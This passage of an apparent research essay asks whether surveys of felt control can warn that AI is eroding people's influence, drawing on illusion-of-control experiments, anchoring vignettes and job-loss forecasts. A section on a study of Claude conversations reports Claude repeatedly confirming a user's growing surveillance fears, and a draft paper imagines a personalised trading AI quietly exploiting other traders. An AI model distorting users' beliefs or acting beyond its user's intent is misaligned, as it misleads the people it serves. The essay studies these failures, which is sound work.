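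Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. Jigsaw recruited daily users, and someone who felt diminished by chatbots would probably have stopped using them. The experiments included people who would never have chosen AI for that task. In the German experiment, people felt much freer to decide if using ChatGPT was optional, which suggests that having a choice about AI can matter a lot. The grants officer did not choose her system, so the experiments with compulsory AI are probably a better guide to her experience than the interviews with daily users.

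People's circumstances also matter, but studies conflict on how. In *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (2025), 462 people worked with AI writing assistants. Their beliefs about who controls their lives shifted differently depending on whether they had a job, and the researchers describe negative effects on the agency of unemployed people. In the Jigsaw study, people with unstable lives reported the biggest gains. The results might conflict because the writing experiment covered only short sessions, or because losing a job is different from having several. Researchers could test these explanations by offering AI to a random half of a large group for six months and asking everyone about their sense of agency in both their tasks and their lives.

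### Fears for society and reports about oneself

National surveys reach far more people, but many of their questions are about society rather than the person answering. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (October 2026), a survey of US adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 52% agreed that AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Among people with jobs, 40% were very or extremely confident that they would control their own career path, and 50% that they could adapt their skills to their current job.

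These answers are compatible, because people can expect to do better than most. They also can't be compared directly, since the 52% is a share of all adults and the 40% leaves out workers who were only fairly confident about their careers. The gap between 50% and 40% is more informative, because the same workers answered both questions on the same scale. Some evidently expect to keep up with AI without controlling where their careers go. However, all three questions are about the future, so they don't measure whether workers have already lost control over their jobs.

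People who use AI are nearly as worried about society as everyone else:

| Expectation | All adults | Used a language model in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates | 83% | 80% |
| Most jobs will pay too little for a decent lifestyle | 68% | 65% |
| People will lose purpose and dignity if work becomes less meaningful | 65% | 61% |

If these fears came mainly from personal experience of AI, recent users would probably differ more from other people. The fears may instead come from news and conversation. If so, a rise in them after a month of alarming headlines would not show that anyone had lost influence.

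People's reports about their own jobs have changed little so far. Nikolova and colleagues cite one study in which the average worker's satisfaction was generally unrelated to their occupation's exposure to AI, and another from Finland in which heavier AI users were no more or less satisfied than others. But an article in the Journal of Management Studies describes satisfaction that rises when firms begin to adopt AI and falls as they adopt more, so the effects could cancel out across firms at different stages.

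AI may also take up too little of the working day for national surveys to detect much effect on felt control. According to Brookings, 43% of US workers say they use AI on the job, but Nikolova and colleagues cite an estimate that it accounts for only 5.2% of work hours. Suppose that felt control falls by 0.76 standard deviations during those hours, as it did for people who had to use ChatGPT, and doesn't change during other hours. If people's answers reflect an average over all their work hours, the national score would fall by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.76 × 0.052). If AI took up half of all work hours, the score would fall by 0.38 standard deviations, which a good survey would easily detect.

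Workers with no say in how their employer uses AI report lower job satisfaction, according to Tech Brew's *Workers who have less say in AI adoption report lower job satisfaction* (2025). This fits the German experiment, but such workers probably have less say over other things too, which could also explain their lower satisfaction. Microsoft surveys workers about AI for its annual Work Trend Index, but it sells AI tools to employers, so it has a commercial interest in results that make those tools look empowering. Its figures may suggest questions for independent surveys, but they are weak evidence that workers have gained control.

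### Following the same workers

No published study seems to have tracked the same workers' sense of control from before their employer introduced AI until well afterwards. Two large studies come close, but they measured other things.

*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses repeated surveys of more than 30,000 US employees by Gallup, the polling company where Makridis works. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% to over 27%. Frequent use was associated with more burnout among people who saw no clear AI strategy at their workplace. Among those who did see one, the association between frequent use and engagement was 0.21 standard deviations more favourable. But when Makridis compared each worker's own responses over time, that difference shrank to 0.06, so more than two-thirds of it apparently came from lasting differences between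 workers.

The main outcomes were engagement, satisfaction and burnout. One of Gallup's twelve engagement questions is about whether workers feel their opinions count, which is close to asking about influence. The benefits of a clear strategy were concentrated in other areas, such as having the right materials and being encouraged to develop.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of AI adoption in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for workers and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots and those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on either, and could rule out any larger than 2%. Yet employers had reorganised tasks and many workers had new ones. A subjective measure would be most useful in cases like this, when people's tasks change without a detectable effect on earnings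 or hours. The study's outcomes did not include how much say workers had over their tasks, and researchers can no longer collect a baseline from 2022.

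## Can people feel in control while losing influence?

When AI changes people's tasks but not their pay, a survey can detect the loss of influence only if people notice it. What people feel and what they can in fact change may combine in four ways:

| | High actual influence | Low actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt agency** | In winter, the grants officer checks the summaries against the files and chooses ten businesses | **Missed alarm:** in spring, she picks from the twenty businesses that the system ranked highest and still feels that she decides |
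| **Low felt agency** | **False alarm:** a committee member often casts the deciding vote, but she is depressed and feels that nothing she does matters | The café owner knows that nobody will read her application, and she is right |

People do not have to judge their influence accurately for a survey to be useful. If everyone overrated it by the same amount every year, the trend would still be right. The trend goes wrong when the size of the error changes:

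change in felt control = change in actual influence + change in error

Suppose the officer's influence falls from 80 to 30 on a 100-point scale between winter and spring. In winter she overrates it by 5 points. By spring she overrates it by 45, because the rankings look sensible and she finishes early. Her answer therefore falls by only 10 points, from 85 to 75. The committee member's influence stays at 80, but depression turns her 5-point overestimate into a 25-point underestimate, so her answer falls by 30 points, from 85 to 55. Anyone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that the committee member had lost more influence than the officer.

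### Illusions of control

Much of the evidence that people overrate their control comes from games of chance. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, described experiments in which people acted as if they could influence pure luck. In one, 53 office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. About half chose their own ticket, and the experimenter picked tickets for the others. Before the draw, Langer asked what price they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen their ticket asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96.

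In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others learned them all at once. Langer then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Feeling involved seems to have led some people to turn down a better chance of winning.

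These results have other explanations, though. People who chose a ticket may have liked the player on it, or dreaded seeing it win after they gave it up. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people expect better luck. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received them at random, then rated their chance of winning from 1 to 9. Choosers averaged 5.49 and the others 5.45, a negligible difference. In some later experiments, a prize was hidden in one of several boxes. A minority of choosers rated their own box as more likely to contain it, but they had favoured that box before they chose it.

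Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, accept that choosing by itself has little effect. They argue that most of Langer's idea still holds, because real gamblers already have beliefs about lucky numbers, and choice is only one of several things that can strengthen such beliefs. Some slot machines, for example, have a button that stops the reels. The machine has already determined the result when the gambler presses it, but many who press it and win have a compelling feeling that they caused the win.

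Klusowski and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that choosing is enough to create an illusion of control. If it were, an employer could keep staff feeling influential just by giving them an override button. However, the researchers mostly measured how likely people thought they were to get a good result, and someone can feel responsible for a result without having expected it.

Good results probably inflate felt control more than choice does. Psychologists study this with a button and a light, and express the person's actual control as

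ΔP = P(light | press) − P(light | no press)

If the light comes on in 75% of rounds whether or not anyone presses the button, ΔP is zero. Yet people in this situation tend to report at least moderate control, according to *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*. When the light comes on rarely, their ratings are closer to the correct value of zero.

A competent AI system could create the same conditions in an office. Suppose three-quarters of the businesses the system picks are still trading a year later, and the officer's review makes no difference to that figure. She sees mostly successes, and because she has reviewed every batch, she has never seen what happens without her review. She could easily conclude that her reviews work. A better system would produce more successes and leave her less to correct, so she could feel more in control as her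 influence fell. This is an extrapolation from lights to grants, but if her error grew in this way, it would hide her loss of influence.

Illusions of control can also benefit people, which gives employers a reason not to correct them. Clark and Wohl describe an experiment in which patients with panic disorder breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke intense anxiety. Patients who believed they could reduce the gas with a dial had fewer panic symptoms, although the dial did nothing. An override button might comfort staff in the same way even if nobody acts when they press it, and their survey answers would then reflect that comfort.

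### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

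Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, which she would not have done on her own. Or she might ask it to write her comment to the planners and then send a draft that misstates her position.

Situational disempowerment is different from losing actual influence. The woman's comment might stop the development, which would mean she had plenty of influence but used it because of a mistake. A grants officer who knew that the system made her decisions, and hated it, might have lost influence without being situationally disempowered. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself either. Sharma and colleagues do not think that people who use GPS are disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars. The study is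 relevant because it gives some idea of whether people object when an AI system steers them.

The conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model first filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A stronger model then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, so the researchers did not have to read private conversations. In most cases the ratings cover only the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. Such potential does not always lead to disempowerment; most doctors, for example, have similar potential to disempower their patients but do not do so.

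| What the model found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the kind in the top row each day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of software conversations. In a typical severe case, a user suspected that people were spying on them, and Claude repeatedly confirmed the suspicions as they grew.

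These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the human rated severe. Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

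Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. If users had noticed the distortion and disliked it, the ratings should have been lower.

Users may have given a thumbs up because the answer was useful or kind, so the rating does not show that they felt in control. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. But a company that relied on user satisfaction to detect disempowerment would have found these conversations reassuring.

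Some users did regret sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that people had acted against their values also got far fewer thumbs up than average. But regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these conversations, so they would mostly have missed people who acted against their values and never realised it. This makes the findings weaker evidence that people notice when it happens.

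Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got more approval than average. Most of these users kept their beliefs, even after some had ended relationships or lost money. The difference may be that an angry reply can show within the hour that a message has failed, while nothing may ever happen to correct a belief about secret surveillance. If so, people's own reports will pick up a loss of influence more reliably when it soon leads to visible failures. The officer's ranking leads to no visible failures, because she never hears from the businesses she doesn't read about.

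Approval could also make the problem worse, since developers partly train chatbots on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores responses roughly as human raters would. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. So this kind of training may not encourage such answers, but it does not reliably discourage them.

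In the rated conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the change was in Claude, in its users, or only in the users who rate conversations.

### When the same answer means different things

Even people who know exactly how much influence they have may describe it differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) reports a survey that asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free and fair election and nothing like that had happened in China.

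King and colleagues suspected that the two groups had different ideas of what counts as "some say" or "a lot of say". They therefore asked everyone to rate several fictional people, described in short "anchoring vignettes", on the scale they used for themselves. The fictional people all lack clean drinking water but differ in what they can do about it. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition would be futile because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

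Everyone reads about the same Moses, so if two people rate him differently, they are probably using the scale differently. Imagine two respondents who answer from 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say):

| Person rated | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Alison | 5 | 4 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| The respondent herself | 4 | 3 |
| **Corrected score** | **4** | **5** |

The corrected score records only where each woman places herself among the three characters, not the number she gave herself. It is 1 if she places herself below Moses, 2 if level with him, 3 if between him and Jane, and so on up to 7 if above Alison. Respondent A claims more say than Respondent B, but she puts herself level with Jane, who thinks voting is futile. Respondent B puts herself above Jane, so her corrected score is higher.

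When King and colleagues corrected the real answers in this way, the order of the two countries reversed. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below Moses's. The samples came from only a few provinces, so they do not represent either country precisely, but the raw answers had ranked the countries in the wrong order.

Vignettes could also reveal whether people's standards change over time. Suppose the survey asks the grants officer each year to rate both herself and Priya, who chooses ten grants from a shortlist of twenty that software has drawn up. In the first year the officer gives herself a 4 and Priya a 2. A year later she gives both of them a 4. Her rating of herself is the same, but she no longer places herself above Priya, because she now thinks someone in Priya's situation has a lot of say.

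The method depends on two assumptions. People must apply the same standard to the characters as to themselves, which they might not do if they felt inferior to the characters. Everyone must also understand each story the same way. If some readers thought Alison got results through personal connections rather than the election, comparing their answers with other people's would be misleading. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* presents later methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

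A further limit matters more with AI. The statistical version of King and colleagues' method assumes that people perceive their own situation correctly on average, and go wrong only when they turn that perception into an answer. But when an AI system decides which options people see, they may not know what they have lost. A café owner who wrongly thinks that an official reads her application will rate herself above a character whose file nobody opens. Vignettes can't correct this error, because she is using the scale correctly.

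### Getting used to less

People may also stop wanting what they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers and economists call the result an adaptive preference. The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they are, because people who have been poor or powerless for a long time may learn to expect little and be content with it.

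Sen found a similar problem in people's reports of their own health, in a passage that King and colleagues quote. The state of Kerala has India's highest literacy rate and life expectancy, but its people report by far the most illness. People report the least in Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor. Americans report even higher rates of illness than Keralans when diseases are compared one by one. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would seem the healthiest of the three. People with schooling and access to doctors probably recognise more of their illnesses and regard fewer of them as a normal part of life.

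Control at work could follow the same pattern. Blauner's textile workers, who had never expected control over their work, showed relatively little sign of missing it. An officer who joins the council after the AI system arrives may think that overturning two of its picks a month is a normal amount of say, while her older colleague remembers making every pick herself. As older staff retire, the average reported sense of control could rise even though nobody's influence has changed.

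Which questions can detect a loss of influence depends on whether people have changed their standards or their wishes. If the officer now calls two overrides a month "a lot of say", a vignette can reveal that her standard has changed. If she has stopped wanting to choose the grants, she may still report accurately how much say she has, but asking whether she is satisfied with it will not reveal the loss. This is another reason for an alarm to rely on descriptive questions rather than evaluative ones.

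A change in what someone wants isn't always a sign of harm, because the officer may have discovered that she prefers visiting businesses to reading their accounts. The council could test this by offering her all sixty files again. If she gladly takes them back, she had probably only resigned herself to losing them. If she declines, she may prefer the new arrangement, but she may also have lost the confidence to choose.

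### False alarms

People can also feel less in control when their influence has not fallen. *Dysphoric Mood States are Related to Sensitivity to Temporal Changes in Contingency* notes that depressed people often have symptoms that resemble helplessness, so a rise in depression could lower the average score on a scale of felt control. Suppose depressed workers score one standard deviation lower than other workers. If the share of workers with depression rose by five percentage points, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. That is as large as the fall in autonomy that the European study estimated for a doubling of industrial robots.

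A well-known theory, called depressive realism, holds that these lower ratings are the accurate ones. In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a light. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* explains that the students could press a button or leave it alone, but the light came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at detecting that they had no control, while the others overestimated theirs. If the theory were true, a survey would become more accurate when more people felt low, and researchers would have most reason to distrust the answers of cheerful people.

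The finding seemed secure for decades, and the review *Illusions of causality* described it as replicated under many conditions. The review also suggested an explanation other than realism. Depressed people tend to be more passive, so they may press the button less often and presumably see more of what happens when they don't press it.

*Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Rachel Msetfi and colleagues that raise another doubt. They found the effect only when the light came on often and there were long pauses between rounds. Imagine a student who presses the button in 20 of 40 rounds. The light comes on in 15 of those 20 rounds and in 15 of the 20 when she doesn't press, so ΔP is zero. But she also sits through pauses in which she cannot press and the light never comes on. If she counts 20 of these pauses as times when she did nothing,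 the light came on in only 15 of 40 such periods:

ΔP = 15/20 − 15/40 = 0.375

If the pauses are counted, a student who says she has some control is right. The depressed students were the ones who failed to consider the pauses.

In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) repeated the button task with 246 online workers and 134 students, varying how much control people really had. They found no evidence that depressive symptoms were related to illusions of control. According to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*, online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, possibly because of anxiety, while depression made little difference among the students.

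So researchers have no good reason to treat gloomy answers as more truthful. The failed replication also suggests that low mood does not always lower people's ratings of their control over a specific thing. It may distort answers about life in general more, since someone can feel helpless and still fairly judge how much control they have over a button. That is a reason to ask the officer how much control she had over last week's grants, as well as how much she has over her life.

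AI itself can cause false alarms. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, summarise evidence that people tend to feel less agency when an AI system seems to have more, even if their objective control is the same. Giving the council's system a name and a voice might therefore lower the officer's score without changing any grants. A week of news reports about AI systems acting on their own could plausibly have a similar effect, by leading workers to see their software as more of an agent and themselves as less of one. This is a guess, because the evidence above concerns how people perceive AI systems, not what they read in the news. Researchers could test it by comparing people who happened to answer just before a big story with those who answered just after.

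### A late drop in felt agency

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, suggests why missed alarms could become more common as AI improves. Its example is a woman whose investment system has learned from three years of her transactions. Its trades feel like hers because they are what she would usually have done. As competition increases, the system starts to exploit less-informed traders. She can see the trades and could stop them, but she overrides none because they still look like her own strategy working well.

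The draft calls this state proxy agency, in which people experience an AI system's actions as a continuation of their own will. It builds on laboratory evidence that people feel more agency when choosing an action comes easily. If an AI system suggests just what someone had in mind, the choice comes very easily, so she may feel like its author although she did little of the choosing. The draft predicts that personalisation changes how felt agency responds to automation:

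| What the AI does | In the grants office | Felt agency with a generic AI | Felt agency with a personalised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She picks ten businesses from sixty | Starting level | Starting level |
| Suggests options | It ranks them and she picks | Lower | The same or higher |
| Drafts a decision | It picks and she can object | Lower still | The same or higher |
| Acts alone | It pays out the grants and she reads a report | Lowest | Drops |

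If the right-hand column is correct, the officer's answers would give no warning until she had lost her chance to object. A survey could also become less sensitive over the years, even if its questions stayed the same, because companies had made their products fit people better.

The draft reports no experiment that tests this prediction. It cites one earlier study in which YouTube's autoplay and recommendations reduced people's sense of agency, and others in which well-designed automation increased it. The experiments in which people felt less in control with ChatGPT fit the column for generic AI, but they did not compare ChatGPT with a system that had learned each person's habits. Daily users' reports that AI has made them more capable are weak evidence for the column for personalised AI, because those users had chosen to keep using it.

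The draft describes results that would prove it wrong. In its proposed experiment, people would play a game in which they compete for a shared resource through an AI-controlled character, and the AI would gradually learn to attack other players. Researchers would record how often people vetoed the AI's moves and how much they felt like the author of those moves. If personalisation made no difference to felt agency at any level of automation, the central idea would fail. If people with a personalised AI began to veto its moves as soon as the attacks started, there would be no dangerous delay in their response.

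### Comparing felt control with tested control

Both kinds of false reading come from the gap between felt and actual control, which the button experiments already measure. The experimenter sets ΔP, asks people how much control they had, and compares the two. People often judge their control quite well. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* reports that their ratings respond to subtle changes in ΔP, though frequent good results also cause errors.

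The council could do something similar in the autumn, when the system picks the grants. It would ask the officer what share of the picks she changes. If she said 30 per cent and the log showed 5 per cent, she would be overestimating by 25 percentage points. The council could also plant applications she ought to reject, to find out whether she still checks the picks she doesn't change.

The spring ranking needs a different test, because no log shows how the files she never opened would have affected her choices. The council could give her sixty of last year's applications twice, a few months apart, with the ranking shuffled the second time. Before the second round, she would guess how many of her ten choices would change. Suppose she guesses two, but seven change. Some of the seven would have changed anyway, since people are not perfectly consistent, so a colleague should do both rounds with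 the same ranking for comparison. If three of the colleague's choices change, the ranking accounts for roughly four of the officer's ten choices, and she has noticed little of its influence.

Better questions might narrow the gap. Clark and Wohl cite evidence that instructions to think analytically reduce the illusion of control. A survey could ask the officer which of last month's grants would have gone to someone else if she had been on holiday, rather than how much control she has. To answer, she would have to consider what happens when she does nothing, which is the half of ΔP that people who always act never observe. The question would need testing, because she might not know the answer.

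Such tests are too slow to give to everyone, but a council could test thirty officers and survey the other thousand. If the thirty overestimated their influence by about the same amount each year, the trend in the survey would be fairly trustworthy. If their overestimate grew after the AI system arrived, the council would know that a steady survey average meant officers had lost influence, and it would have to rely more on the tests.

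This works for tasks that researchers can repeat with something changed, such as the order of a ranking. But they cannot make a government ignore half its citizens for a year to test whether those citizens notice.

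## Have people's own reports given early warning before?

No researcher seems to have tested whether a fall in people's sense of agency predicts a later loss of actual influence. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that asked people about their jobs, homes, partners or country and later recorded what happened. Some of the answers predicted events, but they were better for identifying who was at risk than for detecting when everyone's risk had risen, which is what a warning sign needs to do.

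### Workers' predictions of job loss

Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, used two surveys that question the same people year after year. German workers put their chance of losing their job within two years at 21.4% on average, and 9.7% lost it. Australian workers put their chance of losing their job within one year at 10.1% on average, and 4.9% did.

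Workers therefore overestimated their risk of job loss by a factor of about two, but those who gave higher estimates did lose their jobs more often. In Germany, 5.9% of workers who saw no chance of losing their jobs lost them, compared with 42% of those who were certain they would.

British workers' answers follow the same pattern. Campbell, Carruth and colleagues (2007), in *Job Insecurity and Wages*, compared how likely people thought they were to become unemployed with how many of them did, over about a year in one survey and 15 months in the other:

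| Answer | Became unemployed, 1996–97 | Became unemployed, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely (in 2001, also "no chance") | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| Unlikely | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Evens | Not offered | 12.8% |
| Likely | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Very likely | 17.6% | 32.9% |

Even so, about two-thirds of the people who became unemployed had thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Their risk was low, but they made up 89% of workers in 1996. A warning system that relied on workers who felt threatened would have missed them.

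Workers' answers are useful mainly because they contain private knowledge. A researcher can find out that someone has a temporary contract in a region with high unemployment, but only the worker may know that the firm has no new orders or that her manager has stopped discussing next year. Campbell and colleagues tested this by predicting unemployment from facts about workers and their jobs, from workers' fears, and from both together. They measured the fit on a scale where 0 means the predictors are no help. In 2001, the facts scored 0.085, fears scored 0.087 and the combination scored 0.154, so one question about fears predicted unemployment about as well as all the facts combined. In 1996, fears did much worse than the facts (0.053 against 0.141), but adding them to the facts still raised the score to 0.181.

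Australian data confirm that workers' expectations help predict job loss beyond what the observable facts predict, though only a little. According to *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, each extra percentage point of expected risk is associated with an extra 0.10 to 0.18 points of actual risk. If one worker says 30% and a similar worker says 10%, the first is only about two to four points more likely to lose her job.

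Dickerson and Green also compared each person's answers in different years, so that lasting differences in temperament could not explain the link. In this comparison too, people were more likely to lose their jobs after giving a higher figure than usual.

Whether workers overestimate their risk of losing a job depends on how job loss is defined. *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (Pettinicchi and Vellekoop, 2019) linked Dutch surveys to official records of employment contracts. Workers put their chance of losing their job at 17.7% on average, and 21.9% of them had a contract end within 12 months. Excluding those who got a new contract at the same firm, the figure was 18.1%, close to what workers had expected. But only 3.8% went on to receive unemployment benefits, so by that measure they were far too pessimistic. Predictions of disempowerment would be even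 harder to check, because there is no official record of when a person lost influence.

### Numbers, words and distance

Until 1998 the German survey offered four answers in words, from "definitely not" to "definitely". From 1999 people chose a percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Dickerson and Green examined 6,696 people who answered in both years and found that the percentages predicted job loss better. This makes sense, because people may mean different things by "probably". But the comparison may slightly overstate the advantage of percentages. The survey put the question only to people with jobs, so the sample may leave out some who rightly predicted in 1998 that they would lose their jobs and were out of work a year later.

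Australians could give any whole-number percentage, but nearly all chose round numbers, and a more precise answer such as 67% was no more informative than the nearest multiple of ten. In about 5% of answers, the stated chances of losing a job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100%, which is impossible.

The warnings also covered only a short period. Australians who had feared losing their jobs within a year did not lose them unusually often in the year after that, as they would have if many had been right about the danger and wrong only about the date. So the Australian answers gave at most 12 months' notice, and the German ones, which covered a longer period, at most 24.

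### Who is at risk, and when

If a week of bad news leads every worker to add ten points to her estimate of her chance of losing her job, the workers at greatest risk will still give the highest figures. A researcher who compares workers with one another will therefore find that the answers predict job loss as well as before. But the average will have risen by ten points, and anyone who treats that rise as a warning will raise a false alarm.

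Something like this seems to have happened in Britain. Campbell and colleagues report how many workers saw at least an even chance of losing their job and becoming unemployed within a year:

| | 1986 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw at least an even chance | 15% | 16% | 12% |
| National unemployment rate | 11.3% | 7.2% | 4.9% |

Fear was slightly more common in 1997 than in 1986, although unemployment had fallen by more than a third and kept falling afterwards. Americans were also unusually worried in the mid-1990s. Over longer periods, average fear in both countries broadly followed the economic cycle, which doesn't show that fear changes before the economy does.

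The Reserve Bank of Australia paper found a different kind of error. In the 2001 downturn and the global financial crisis, workers' estimates of their risk rose by more than the real risk did. Since about 2013, workers have also overestimated their risk by more than they did before the crisis. A fixed threshold, such as an average estimate of 12%, would therefore correspond to different levels of real risk in different decades.

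Fear of unemployment has also preceded slower pay growth, a loss that is closer to disempowerment. Campbell and colleagues found that British men who thought unemployment very likely had hourly pay growth about 12 percentage points lower over the next year than men who thought it very unlikely. Among men who stayed in the same job, the difference was about 7 points. There was no clear link for women. Frightened workers may bargain less hard, in which case their fear helps cause the loss it predicts. Alternatively, trouble at a firm may both frighten staff and hold down pay. If the first explanation is right, publishing survey results showing that workers are losing influence might itself weaken them a little.

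### Feelings and exits

People asked about job loss have to make a forecast. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, studied how people rated their satisfaction with their job, home, partner or health, which is closer to rating felt agency. They used about 700,000 observations of tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia to check whether low satisfaction in one year preceded what they call "get-me-out-of-here" actions in the next.

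The chance of leaving a job rose fairly steadily as people's ratings of it fell. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior* reports that people who rated their job 2 out of 7 had a 25% chance of leaving it, compared with 10% for those who rated it 6. The magazine describes this as the chance of quitting in the next quarter, but Kaiser and Oswald measured what people did by the following year.

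In nine of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score also predicted these actions better than a set of facts including income, education and marital status. The margins were mostly small, and neither was a strong predictor. For British job changes, the model with the satisfaction score explained 4.4% of the variation, and the model with the other facts explained 2.0%. Three-quarters of the people who rated their job 2 out of 7 were still in it a year later.

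These results are good evidence that people use a scale of feelings consistently, but much weaker evidence that feelings could warn of disempowerment, because the people in the study mostly chose the event that their feelings predicted. When someone leaves a job she dislikes, her earlier rating partly reflects what she already meant to do. A disempowered person may be unable to leave. Two of the three comparisons in which the satisfaction score did worse were about hospital visits, which patients often don't choose, but the differences in those two were tiny.

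Suppose 100 grants officers rate their jobs 2 out of 7, and 25 of them leave within a year because other councils are hiring. A few years later, the other councils use the same AI system and have stopped hiring. Another 100 officers give the same rating, but only five find somewhere to go. Resignations have fallen by four-fifths, so an employer who tracked them might think morale had recovered. The survey would still record 100 unhappy people, but low ratings would no longer predict resignations as they did before, even though the officers' position had got worse.

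### Egypt and Tunisia before 2011

The best-known claim that feelings gave warning of a political upheaval concerns the Arab Spring. Gallup asks people to rate their present and expected future lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and classifies them as "thriving" if they rate the present at least 7 and the future at least 8. Clifton and Morales report in *Egyptians', Tunisians' Well-Being Plummets Despite GDP Gains* that the share of Egyptians who were thriving fell by 17 percentage points between 2005 and 2010, to 12%. In Tunisia, the share fell by 10 points in two years.

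External indicators, by contrast, were improving. GDP grew in both countries, and Tunisia rose from 40th to 32nd in the World Economic Forum's competitiveness ranking, as Gallup later noted. The National's *Pre-revolution Tunisians were growing gloomier, poll shows* says that few observers, if any, had expected a revolution there.

Gallup's question about satisfaction with personal freedom comes fairly close to measuring felt agency. According to Gallup's *Egypt*, 77% of Egyptians were satisfied with their personal freedom in 2005 and 47% in 2010. Only 28% had confidence in the honesty of elections, and 4% had expressed an opinion to a public official, the lowest figure among about 150 countries.

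Much of this is hindsight. Gallup's last interviews in Egypt before the uprising ended on 26 October 2010, and the protests began on 25 January 2011. HuffPost's *Egyptian, Tunisian Well-Being Dropped As GDP Rose* covered Gallup's findings as a new report on the ninth day of the protests. The share of Egyptians who were thriving had fallen most steeply between 2007 and 2008. An analyst who raised the alarm then would have given more than two years' notice, while one who waited for the final interviews would have given three months at most. Either lead time counts only if the analyst had decided beforehand how big a fall would be a warning.

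Knowing what happened also makes it easier to choose the right survey question. Egyptians' satisfaction with public transport fell from 78% to 48% in a single year, while their satisfaction with freedom took five years to fall by the same amount. Before January 2011, someone reading the survey could reasonably have concluded that public transport was Egypt's most urgent problem.

To judge the alarm, we would need to know how often it would have been false. After the decline, Egypt and Tunisia ranked alongside Libya and Yemen, which also had uprisings in 2011, but also alongside Morocco, whose king kept his throne. Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues found in *Unhappy Development* that life satisfaction was fairly low and falling in many developing Arab countries in the late 2000s. If, for example, 20 countries had shown a similar fall and four had then had an uprising, 16 of the 20 alarms would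 have been false.

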